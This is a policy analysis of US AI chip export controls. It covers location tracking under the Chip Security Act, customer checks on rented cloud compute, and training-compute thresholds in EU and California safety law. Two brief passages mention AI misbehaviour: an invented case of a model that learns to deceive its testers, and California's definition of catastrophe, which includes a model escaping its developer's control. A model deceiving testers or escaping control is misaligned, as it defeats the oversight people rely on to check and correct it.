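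The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the committee version would need the equivalent of ten full-time BIS employees and cost $12 million through 2031. Those employees would have to write the rules, process applications, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. They could not inspect many data centres themselves, so companies would do most of the checking.

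### Dangerous uses that tracking would miss

In the first of three invented cases, a company in Texas trains a model that learns to deceive its testers. In the second, a criminal group rents a few hundred chips in Malaysia to run cyberattacks. In the third, a Malaysian firm ships its chips to Shenzhen.

The act would help only with the third case. It exempts all chips inside the United States, so it would not affect the Texas company. The criminals' chips are where they should be and would pass every check. They would also pass if a Chinese company rented them over the internet. Under the June text, Commerce would look for ways to detect chips that someone has illegally "accessed", but the requirement that follows covers only chips that have gone to the wrong country.

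The act serves strategic denial, and it requires the Pentagon to report each year on how the Chinese military's Rocket Force uses AI. It does little for misuse prevention and almost nothing for safety oversight. The 2025 version offered slightly more because it would have had Commerce study ways to check what chips were computing. A regulator could one day have used such checks to detect a very large training job. The removal of this provision is the clearest loss for safety advocates, although it promised only a study.

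The act also has something to offer supporters of market spread. The original bill said that better tracking could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to more countries. The June text requires Commerce to include any such changes it recommends in its reports to Congress. A country that now needs a licence for every large order might get its chips faster if each chip reported its location. This arrangement could suit the Gulf states or Malaysia, but Commerce does not have to recommend or make any such change.

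### Supporters and opponents

The House sponsors included both leaders of the select committee on China, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi (Office of Congressman Bill Huizenga, *Huizenga, Foster, Moolenaar, and Krishnamoorthi Introduce the Chip Security Act*). They argue that China should not have these chips, that smugglers are getting them anyway, and that BIS needs help to stop the smuggling. FDD Action (2026), a hawkish foreign policy group, endorsed the bill because it would make existing controls more effective. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 for the bill (Office of Congressman Bill Huizenga, *UNANIMOUS*).

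The CAIS Action Fund gives similar reasons. Its long defence of the bill concerns smuggling, American competitiveness and threats to American interests, and hardly mentions the catastrophes its parent organisation worries about most. The fund may believe that keeping chips from China makes those catastrophes less likely, and it may also want governments to get used to knowing where AI chips are. But its public case does not depend on either motive, and readers could accept it without knowing anything about AI safety.

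Companies that sell tracking tools have a simpler interest, since a legal requirement would give them customers. The White House was receptive to the idea at first. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, it called on the government to explore location verification for advanced chips. Trump moved to promote AI exports the same month.

Nvidia has resisted endorsing the bill. Its main concern seems to be losing the trust of foreign customers, who may buy a worse chip from Huawei if they think an American one sends information to Washington. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, which represents technology companies, called the tracking requirements "burdensome", said the technology was untested at scale, and asked for a full review of its feasibility first. They also pointed out that some data centres have no internet connection.

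The later drafts addressed several of these complaints. Commerce must now begin with a feasibility study, and audits would work in a building without internet access. But many in the industry still opposed the bill in 2026, which suggests that they had objections besides workability. The CAIS Action Fund thinks the real reason is money, and quotes David Sacks, usually an ally of Nvidia on exports, who said that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". Smuggled chips do bring Nvidia revenue, but when chips are scarce it could sell most of them to somebody else, so the fear of losing foreign customers explains its position at least as well.

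Beijing opposes the bill too. In July 2026 it denounced this and two other chip bills as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

### Is location checking a back door?

Critics worried about cybersecurity compare the bill with the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s. The chip encrypted phone calls, but the government would hold keys that let the police decrypt them. Security experts warned that criminals or foreign spies might exploit the same access. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could block the government's access while keeping the encryption. The government abandoned the scheme after a fierce public reaction.

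China revived the argument in July 2025, when it questioned Nvidia about the H20. Nvidia replied publicly that its chips had no back doors, kill switches or spyware, and that back doors and kill switches were a bad idea.

The CAIS Action Fund replies that timing checks differ from the Clipper chip because they would read none of the data on a chip and could not slow it down or turn it off. They could come as a software update that the chip's owner controls and can inspect. Nvidia's products already report each chip's temperature and power use, which reveal more about a customer's work than a rough location does. The fund also quotes Nvidia's remark that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors".

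This answer is convincing on timing checks, but Nvidia and Beijing had more reason to worry in 2025 than the fund acknowledges. The original bill would have required Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Making a chip work worse after a theft requires some mechanism, and foreign buyers could reasonably wonder who else might trigger it. The bill required only a study, not a kill switch, but that might not have reassured a customer planning a ten-year investment. The June 2026 text removed the study and added the clause on kill switches, so the objection is much weaker now.

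The fund also overstates the bill's privacy protections when it says that location data would stay with companies unless they found evidence of smuggling or tampering. Both versions of the bill let Commerce keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and demand the information needed to maintain it. A French bank might not mind this, but a government building its own data centres to depend less on Washington probably would.

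The fund promises that the owner will control the software. This assures foreign buyers that the US government cannot secretly use it against them, but it also lets a dishonest owner turn it off. The designers could prevent that by making the chip stop working unless it regularly proved its location, but that would be a geofence. Congress has therefore chosen a system that can raise an alarm but cannot punish anyone by itself, and that relies on buyers' fear of losing future supplies to deter misuse.

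The wording of an American law cannot fully settle the dispute, because foreign buyers also have to trust that the software does only what Nvidia says. They already take that risk each time they install an Nvidia update. Letting outsiders inspect the location code would reduce the risk but would not satisfy Beijing, which wants its companies to buy Chinese chips anyway and benefits from doubts about American ones.

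### Agreement without shared reasons

Coalitions like this one rest on what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in a 1995 article, called "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept a particular decision without agreeing on the principle behind it. One person may want to protect an endangered species because nature has value in itself, another because the animal keeps an ecosystem stable, and a third because it might yield a medicine, but all three can vote for the same law. Sunstein thought that judges and legislators rely on such agreements constantly, since a society that had to settle its deepest disagreements first would decide very little.

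The idea only partly fits the Chip Security Act. Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi and FDD Action support the measure for the same reason, so it does not describe them. It fits better when the coalition includes the CAIS Action Fund, or a White House that wanted both more exports and fewer smuggled chips. These supporters could agree that a chip sold to Malaysia should stay in Malaysia without agreeing on whether the purpose was to weaken China's army, make exports safe enough to expand or keep track of a dangerous technology.

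Such an agreement should hold while the question stays narrow, but weaken when somebody has to apply the measure to a new case. The June text leaves several such cases to the Commerce Department. For instance, once chips report their location, should Saudi Arabia get them without a licence? Supporters of market spread would say yes, because they accepted the trackers to make exports easier. Supporters of denial might answer that a chip in Riyadh can still be used by a Chinese company. A safety advocate would want to know what the Saudis planned to train.

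The review of stronger methods could divide them again. Checks on what chips compute would strongly interest safety advocates. Some China hawks would also like them as a way to find Chinese customers in foreign data centres. Exporters would object that no bank or government would accept such checks.

The members may have voted 42–0 for the bill because it had become cheap and weak by March 2026, and nobody had to give anything up. The budget office's figures are consistent with this. But the chip industry lobbied against even the milder version, and the bill made no quick progress towards a full House vote on its own, which suggests that it still required some people to give something up.

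The opponents' reasons differ even more than the supporters' do. Nvidia objects to tracking because it wants foreign customers, including Chinese ones, to keep buying its chips, while the Chinese government wants its companies to stop needing them.

### Into the defence bill for 2027

Most bills never get a vote of their own in both chambers, so sponsors try to attach them to the annual defence bill, the NDAA, which Congress passes every year. U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* shows that Huizenga drafted the Chip Security Act as an amendment to the defence bill in 2025, but the attempt failed. In July 2026 senators put the act into their version of the bill, along with two other measures. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a news report that the senator's office republished, describes all three as top priorities for members of both parties who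 wanted to "starve China of AI chips".

The three bills deal with different ways for China to get computing power:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwells to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress a say in later sales |
| Chip Security Act | Detect chips that smugglers have moved from permitted countries |
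| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China |

The Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act would work better together than alone. Sam Winter-Levy, who wrote the analysis of chip strategies before the Diffusion Rule, told Transformer in 2025 that location checks make sense only if the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and he doubted that it would for much longer. If BIS can approve any sale it likes, smuggling matters less. The AI Overwatch Act would set a firm rule that location tracking could help enforce, at least for a while. Senators cut the act's ban from two years to 18 months in July. The MATCH Act would affect companies such as ASML, and through them the Chinese chip factories that could otherwise make up for lost imports.

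The technology industry opposed all three bills, and the White House had not taken a public position on them. Williams (2026) reports in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* that the House passed its own defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212. Senate Democrats blocked debate because of the Iran war and the bill's cost. The GAIN AI Act had reached a similar point the year before, but Nvidia and the White House then got it removed.

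Nvidia was in a much weaker position this time. Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026 over his relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. House members questioned him in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, the door "must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, wanted to know how Huang had raised profits at the expense of national security and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

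Scott mattered because his committee oversees export controls. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that he first signalled support for the package that same day. The Business Times reports that he approved the bills before he opened the hearing, and that his approval allowed negotiators to include them. Huang's answers therefore cannot have changed Scott's mind, although the scandal that led to the hearing may have. The measures were months old, and the sponsors had settled most of their content by July. The scandal seems to have made it harder for Nvidia's allies to remove them quietly.

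Banks, who leads the Overwatch bill in the Senate, said that the hearing "made the case" for passing the legislation immediately. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports that he also cited a Ronald Reagan Institute survey in which 57% of Americans supported strict limits on sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them.

The president could still refuse to sign, but that would mean rejecting the whole defence budget. Darrell West of Brookings said in Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) that Trump would have to accept almost anything in the bill because he wanted more defence spending and money for the Iran war. On 3 December Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, estimated the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to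 65%.

The odds soon improved. The final text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, includes language from all three acts, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). Congress had not passed it as of 9 December 2026, but The Business Times expected it to do so within days.

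If Trump signs the act in December and the final bill keeps the deadlines from June, Commerce will have until about July 2027 to tell Congress which tracking methods it has chosen, and until that December to issue a final rule. The guaranteed ban on Blackwell sales could end in June 2028. BIS might therefore have to catch smugglers with much the same tools as before for the first year of the ban, and the trackers might be available to help enforce it for only about six months.

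## Customer checks for rented compute: from cybercrime to China's remote access

The Chip Security Act would not catch a Malaysian company that kept its chips in Johor and rented them to a customer in Shenzhen. The main tool for controlling rental is a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which the company renting out the chips finds out who is using them. American officials first wanted these checks in 2021 to catch hackers, and then in 2023 to learn which foreigners were training very large models. In November 2026 they added the checks to the controls on China.

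### Renting chips instead of buying them

A cloud company puts chips in a data centre and lets customers use them over the internet, usually for an hourly fee. An hour on an Nvidia B300, which American rules bar from China, cost $7.72 at the end of October 2026, according to an index that The Business Times cites. The chips stay in the data centre while the customer uploads data and code and downloads the results, which may include the weights of a finished model.

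For years export controls did not cover remote access to chips. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The 2023 extension of the controls to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries concerned only who received the chips, so a Malaysian company could still buy H100s and rent every one to Alibaba.

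Several companies may stand between a chip and its user. *The New York Times* reported that the firm Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL. An exporter that checked only its direct customer would not have found Alibaba. Such arrangements were common. Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese firms dominate the rental market in South-East Asian data centres.

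### What a cloud company can find out

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking, where they help stop money laundering. A cloud company using them collects a customer's name, address, email, phone number and source of payment, and records the IP addresses from which the customer logs in. If the customer is a company, the check should also establish who owns it. Ownership is hard to establish because a Singapore firm, for example, may belong to a Cayman Islands holding company whose parent is in Hangzhou.

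The cloud company also knows, from running the hardware, how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much power they draw. The number of chips and the rental time limit how much computation the customer can do. For example, 1,000 H100s can perform at most about 10²⁴ operations in ten days. Usage patterns suggest what kind of work the chips are doing. Training keeps all the chips steadily busy and sends heavy traffic between them, while a chatbot's load rises and falls with its users' daily routines.

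A cloud company does not normally look at a customer's data, code or model. Hospitals, banks and rival AI developers rent computing power on the understanding that the provider will not read their files. Some chips, including the H100, also offer "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the hardware, so that the owner of the machine cannot read it. The company can therefore often tell that a customer is training a large model, but not whether the model is meant to translate novels or find flaws in software. It usually learns of misuse from outsiders, such as a victim who complains that an attack came from one of its servers.

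The identity checks raise privacy problems. A cloud company must also check Americans to learn which customers are foreign. The records would also be valuable to a thief or a curious government because they would show who was using how much computing power and from where.

### How the purpose changed

| Measure | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (January 2021) | Commerce must write rules that make American cloud companies identify foreign customers | Still standing, without a final rule to carry it out |
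| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Commerce must also propose reports on foreigners' very large training runs | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Proposed BIS rule (January 2024) | Customer identification and training reports together | Never finished |
| Remote Access Security Act | BIS may control remote use of listed technology | Passed the House; not yet law |
| BIS rule on H200 sales (January 2026) | Chinese buyers must screen those who use the chips remotely | In force |
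| BIS remote-access rule (November 2026) | A licence for chips in data centres that rent substantial compute to Chinese-headquartered companies | In force; open to comments until 19 January 2027 |

President Trump signed the 2021 order on the last full day of his first term. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers, launching attacks from them and moving on before investigators could trace them. The order aimed to prevent this misuse and had little to do with AI. It also provided for "special measures" that would let the Commerce Department restrict accounts held by particular people or opened from particular countries.

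President Biden's AI order added a second purpose to customer checks. American cloud companies would have to report when a foreigner used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster of roughly 100,000 H100s or the equivalent. The stated reason was still hacking, but reporting now depended on the size of the training run, as it does in most proposals for safety oversight. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had proposed a KYC scheme for frontier AI that year so that governments could spot risky projects early.

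The proposed rule of January 2024 tried to serve both purposes. It would have required each American cloud company to keep a written programme for identifying foreign customers, make its foreign resellers do the same, and certify this to Commerce every year. Companies that already worked hard to prevent abuse could have applied for an exemption. Cloud companies complained about the cost and warned that customers would move to foreign competitors that asked fewer questions. Biden left office without a final rule, and when Trump revoked the AI order, the training reports lost their legal basis. Commerce has shown no public sign of reviving the rest since.

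By then Congress was more interested in China. New York Republican Mike Lawler's Remote Access Security Act would extend BIS's powers over exports to cover remote use, but would not itself require customer checks. The House passed it overwhelmingly in January 2026. *No Red Flags*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), still listed it among upcoming laws on 4 December.

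The January 2026 rule that allowed H200 sales, published in the Federal Register, requires the recipient of the chips to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. Unusually, this means a Chinese cloud company that buys H200s must screen its own customers, many of them Chinese, on behalf of the US government. BIS would find it hard to check whether the company did this properly.

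### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security attached a condition to advanced chips rather than wait for Congress to give it power over remote use. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers these chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or another embargoed country. If the data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence.

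Data centres that already had Chinese customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". The penalty threatens only future chip deliveries, so BIS has less leverage over an operator that has all the chips it wants. The rule also makes claims about the legality of earlier rentals that Morrison Foerster consider contestable. The Remote Access Security Act would give controls on rental a firmer legal basis.

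"Significant" means more than 12 million on BIS's scale of processing power, or about 750 H100s. This is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule let a buyer import each year without a licence. A cluster of that size needs about one megawatt, roughly a tenth of the minimum a satellite can reliably detect. If the chips were busy 40% of the time, they would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. The threshold is therefore too low to single out the most dangerous training runs. It suits strategic denial better, because many mid-sized clusters add up to a lot of computing power for China. Garcia Herrero thinks the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

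Operators cannot escape the rule by splitting a Chinese customer's work among data centres that they run as one system, because BIS adds those sites together. But a Chinese company might rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. The slow links between sites would make this a poor way to train one large model, but it could work well for running trained models.

The rule proposed in 2024 focused on personal details and payments, while the new one requires "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership. Under export law, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, so an operator that avoids asking questions still takes a risk.

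The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that picks videos or products for each user, because BIS does not see them as the same security threat. Operators therefore need to know who their customers are and what they use the chips for. ByteDance could use thousands of rented chips to choose TikTok videos, but the same chips would count towards the limit if it used them to train a language model. An operator cannot easily tell the difference without looking at the customer's work, so it will probably accept a signed promise and watch for suspicious patterns.

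The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which suggests the administration was divided, since BIS had been approving large chip sales to China that year. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

### One customer, three verdicts

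Suppose a Singapore company whose parent company is in Hangzhou wants to rent 100,000 H100s for a month from an American cloud company's data centre in Johor. The customer gives its real name, pays with its own money and truthfully says it will train a general-purpose model. At 40% utilisation, the run will take slightly more than 10²⁶ operations. The conditions below are based on each purpose of customer checks rather than on any single law.

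| Purpose of the check | What matters | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse prevention | True identity and signs of harmful activity | Accept the customer and respond to any complaints |
| Safety oversight | Size of the training run | Accept the customer, but report the run to a regulator, which may ask for tests |
| Strategic denial | Headquarters of the ultimate parent, and total compute | Refuse unless BIS grants a licence |

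If the parent were in Texas, the third objection would disappear and the other two verdicts would stay the same. If the Hangzhou company wanted only 1,000 chips, nobody would need to report the run to a safety regulator, but the deal would still need a licence. If a criminal in Ohio rented eight chips with a stolen credit card to write scam messages, only the check for misuse could stop him. The 2021 order would not have covered him, because it concerned foreigners.

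These differences affect who bears the cost. Misuse prevention needs some kind of check on every customer, including thousands who spend a few dollars. Safety reports would concern a handful of very large customers, who can afford the paperwork. Checks for strategic denial affect far fewer customers than checks for misuse, but each may take lawyers days to trace a customer's owners through several countries.

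One form could collect the information for all three purposes, but the answers would have different consequences. A safety regulator wants a developer in Hangzhou to report its training run honestly. If the same form leads to the developer being refused compute, it has a strong reason to use a shell company, and the regulator then gets a false report or none. A government could keep the safety reports from export officials, but supporters of strategic denial would hardly accept one American agency knowing about a forbidden Chinese training run and not telling another.

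### The first effects

The rule had been in force for less than three weeks by early December 2026, so most of the evidence is forecasts and cancelled deals. Z.AI, a leading Chinese developer, had planned to release its flagship model GLM-5.5 in November. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that American companies' defences against distillation had already delayed it, and that the rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters, but the company says it performs as well as much larger models. If that is true, a shortage of rented chips may hurt Chinese developers less than the delay to GLM-5.5 suggests.

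Moonshot's fear that its release cycle would double is based on losing all its computing power abroad. The rule is less drastic, since BIS will judge licence applications case by case and small rentals remain legal. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese labs may train their models in China and run them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would reverse what many of them did before and increase their need for the H200s that Beijing has been slow to let in.

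The rule has already hurt data-centre companies in South-East Asia. Nanos and his colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four countries there, that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had put loans on hold. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Malaysia has a lot to lose. It attracted RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), though only some of those projects depend on Chinese customers.

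The Malaysian government seems anxious to avoid further trouble with Washington, which has threatened import restrictions and new licence rules for countries that tolerate evasion. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that the government advised operators not to serve seven companies on an American blacklist, including Megaspeed. Washington thus got a foreign government to help enforce its customer checks without offering anything in return.

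American AI companies may benefit from the rule. Stan (2026) reports, in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, that the price of an hour on a B300 fell by 7% in under a month, to $7.19 on Liquid Compute's index, and that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Fewer customers can now bid for the same chips, which would tend to lower prices, but a few weeks of falling prices do not prove that the rule caused the fall. If the trend lasts, a rule meant to deny China computing power will also have made more of it available to American companies, by a different route from the one that supporters of the GAIN AI Act proposed.

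American cloud companies have another advantage because they are exempt from the new country licences, which their local competitors have to apply for. The exemption depends on monthly reports, and the companies still need a licence to rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. Even so, Microsoft may be able to get chips to rent out in Johor next year sooner than YTL can.

### Renting to China under supervision

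Some analysts of export controls have suggested refusing to sell China advanced chips while renting it computing power under supervision. American cloud companies would serve known Chinese businesses, turn away military ones and record how much each customer used. The US government could order them to stop at any time, but it can't cut off access to a chip that is already in China. The fees would go to American companies, and Chinese developers would keep writing software for Nvidia's chips instead of Huawei's. The proposal therefore offers something to those who want to deny China advanced chips, those who want to spread American technology and those who want leverage over China.

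Hawks object that cutting off a customer does not take back the models it has already trained. A Chinese lab that rented 10,000 H100s for a month could perform about 10²⁵ operations, download the weights and run copies of its model at home on a few dozen chips each. If the US government then closed the account, it would make little difference. This is a serious problem for the proposal when customers train models, but less so when they only run them, because they need the rented chips every day and would notice the loss at once. A cloud company could try to allow running models and forbid training them, but it would have to rely on limits on cluster size and on traffic patterns that a clever customer might disguise.

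Chinese firms have reasons to refuse as well. They would put their most valuable code on machines that belong to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which compete with them or invest in companies that do. They could also lose access overnight, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June 2026. Beijing restricts the transfer of some data abroad and wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips. But the rental boom in Johor shows that many Chinese firms will accept considerable risk to use Nvidia's hardware. They might also rent from American companies if they had no better choice, though they probably wouldn't let American inspectors read their code.

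Privacy advocates worry about the effect on other customers. Stricter supervision requires cloud companies to look more closely at their customers' work, and tools built to inspect a lab in Hangzhou would work equally well on a newspaper in Paris. European governments already dislike depending on American cloud companies. Checking only who the customers are, how many chips they use and for how long would be much less intrusive, but would miss most of what hawks want to know.

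Under the November rule, BIS could experiment by licensing a data centre to serve Chinese customers on strict conditions. Chinese companies can also legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out. American officials could inspect those sites more easily than any in Johor, but the companies would face less supervision there, because the November rule covers only data centres overseas and the checks on foreign customers that BIS proposed in 2024 have not taken effect.

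## Training-compute thresholds: deciding which developers face safety rules

The November 2026 rule on rented chips concerns Chinese companies, so it does nothing about an American developer that trains a dangerous model. A law meant to supervise such developers has to specify which ones it covers. The European Union and California both do this by counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Critics object that this count is a poor measure of danger, and some supporters of chip controls on China oppose any compute rules at home.

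### Estimating training compute

For most language models, one formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the words or word-pieces in its training text. The 6 is roughly how many operations the chips perform per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter then takes about four more.

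Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, close to the figures for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024. The training compute is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is over three times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but about a third of California's threshold of 10²⁶. The 10,000 H100s in the invented licence application would take about three and a half months to train it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $70 million, using a rental price they call optimistic. At that rate, this run would cost about $25 million, not counting staff or experiments.

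Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and estimates of training compute count just that fraction. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Its main training run used 14.8 trillion tokens and so took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold.

### Total operations and operations per second

American export rules limit the speed of each chip, while a training threshold limits the total number of operations, which depends on the chips' speed, how many there are and how long they run. Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100, which was fast enough to need a licence under the 2022 rules, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, it would take about a thousand years to reach the EU's threshold.

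Chip export limits and training-compute thresholds can give opposite results. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the 2023 export limits, but 100,000 of them, busy 40% of the time, would pass 10²⁶ operations in about six and a half months. Conversely, an American company could own a million H100s, use them only to run finished models, and never cross a training threshold. Each measure suits its purpose, since an export official has to judge the chip itself, while a safety regulator wants to find particular projects.

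President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold for training runs and also required reports on clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s.

### What the EU and California require

The EU's extra duties concern "systemic risk", while California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, concerns "catastrophic risk". According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, that term covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, including one in which a model escapes its developer's control.

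| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Duties above it | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and attack | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents, and protect whistleblowers |
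| Extra duties for large companies | None | With annual revenue above $500 million: publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and disclose the results |
| Models below the threshold | The Commission can include them because of their capabilities | Not covered |

The 400-billion-parameter model would therefore face all of the EU's duties for systemic risk and none of California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes another difference: California makes developers publish facts that the EU has them give to regulators.

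SB 53 ended up weaker than its first supporters wanted. An analysis by the California Assembly lists changes made in response to opponents. The sponsors dropped mandatory independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded models below the compute threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions. A state department must review the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. The attorney general can still seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

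The rules that remain mainly help the state learn about the risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma in which governments may entrench bad rules if they act early and may leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and requires them to disclose enough for officials to check them.

Neither jurisdiction seems to have changed its threshold in 2026, although one group of researchers has proposed raising the EU's to 10²⁶. New York and Illinois have passed laws like California's, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California may soon go much further. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on compulsory outside checks, auditors inside AI companies and kill switches (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). *Policy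 can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the proposals published in November included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors.

On 7 December, state legislators introduced several bills, including SB 27, which would limit the proportion of compute that companies can use for AI research and development (Mowshowitz, *RTFB*, 2026). By contrast, a federal proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026).

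### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler think regulators should use training compute to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Models trained with more compute tend to predict their training data more accurately. Models that predict better tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier, because people can misuse them for worse purposes and will rely on them more. They admit that all three links are imprecise, which makes compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

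The advantages of a compute threshold are mostly practical. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the code or data. Training compute rises with cost, so universities and small companies are usually exempt. A threshold is also hard to cheat. A developer could adjust a model to score low on a test for dangerous abilities, but using less compute to stay under a threshold normally makes the model worse.

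Because training compute is a crude measure, Heim and Koessler would mostly use it to trigger modest duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model. The test results would then determine whether the developer needs expensive precautions. American environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before carrying out a full risk assessment.

### The case against compute as a measure of risk

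Sara Hooker calls the existing thresholds shortsighted in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). At the time, she ran the research lab of Cohere, an AI developer that published *The Limits of Thresholds*, a guide for policymakers based on her essay. She argues that the relationship between compute and ability is changing too quickly for a fixed threshold to work, that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that no government has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. She also thinks the laws define how to count compute so loosely that developers can exploit the gaps.

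Her best evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. But the parameter counts exaggerate the reduction in compute, because Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. By the formula, training Falcon took 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations and training Llama took 7.2 × 10²³, about a fifth as many. That is still a large improvement in less than a year.

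Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that moves each year to cover a set percentage of new models, and would combine several measures into an index of risk. A moving threshold would stay up to date, but a developer could not be sure before training whether its model would be covered. The threshold would also cover the same share of models no matter how many were dangerous.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misdescribes the laws, which mostly use compute to decide whom to examine. They are right about this, and much of her essay is compatible with their proposal. But a first filter handles false alarms much better than misses, because testing can clear a harmless model that crosses the threshold, while the law may never require a test of a dangerous model that stays below it.

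The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether dangerous abilities will appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that they probably will, since the leading language models have consistently been those that used the most. Even if that continues, models trained with less compute will later gain the same abilities, and the law has to address those models too.

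### What the thresholds miss

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts improvements in algorithms at about 400% a year. If the computation needed for a given ability falls fourfold each year, an ability that first takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations would take 5 × 10²⁵ a year later, below California's threshold. After three years it would take about 3 × 10²⁴, below the EU's too.

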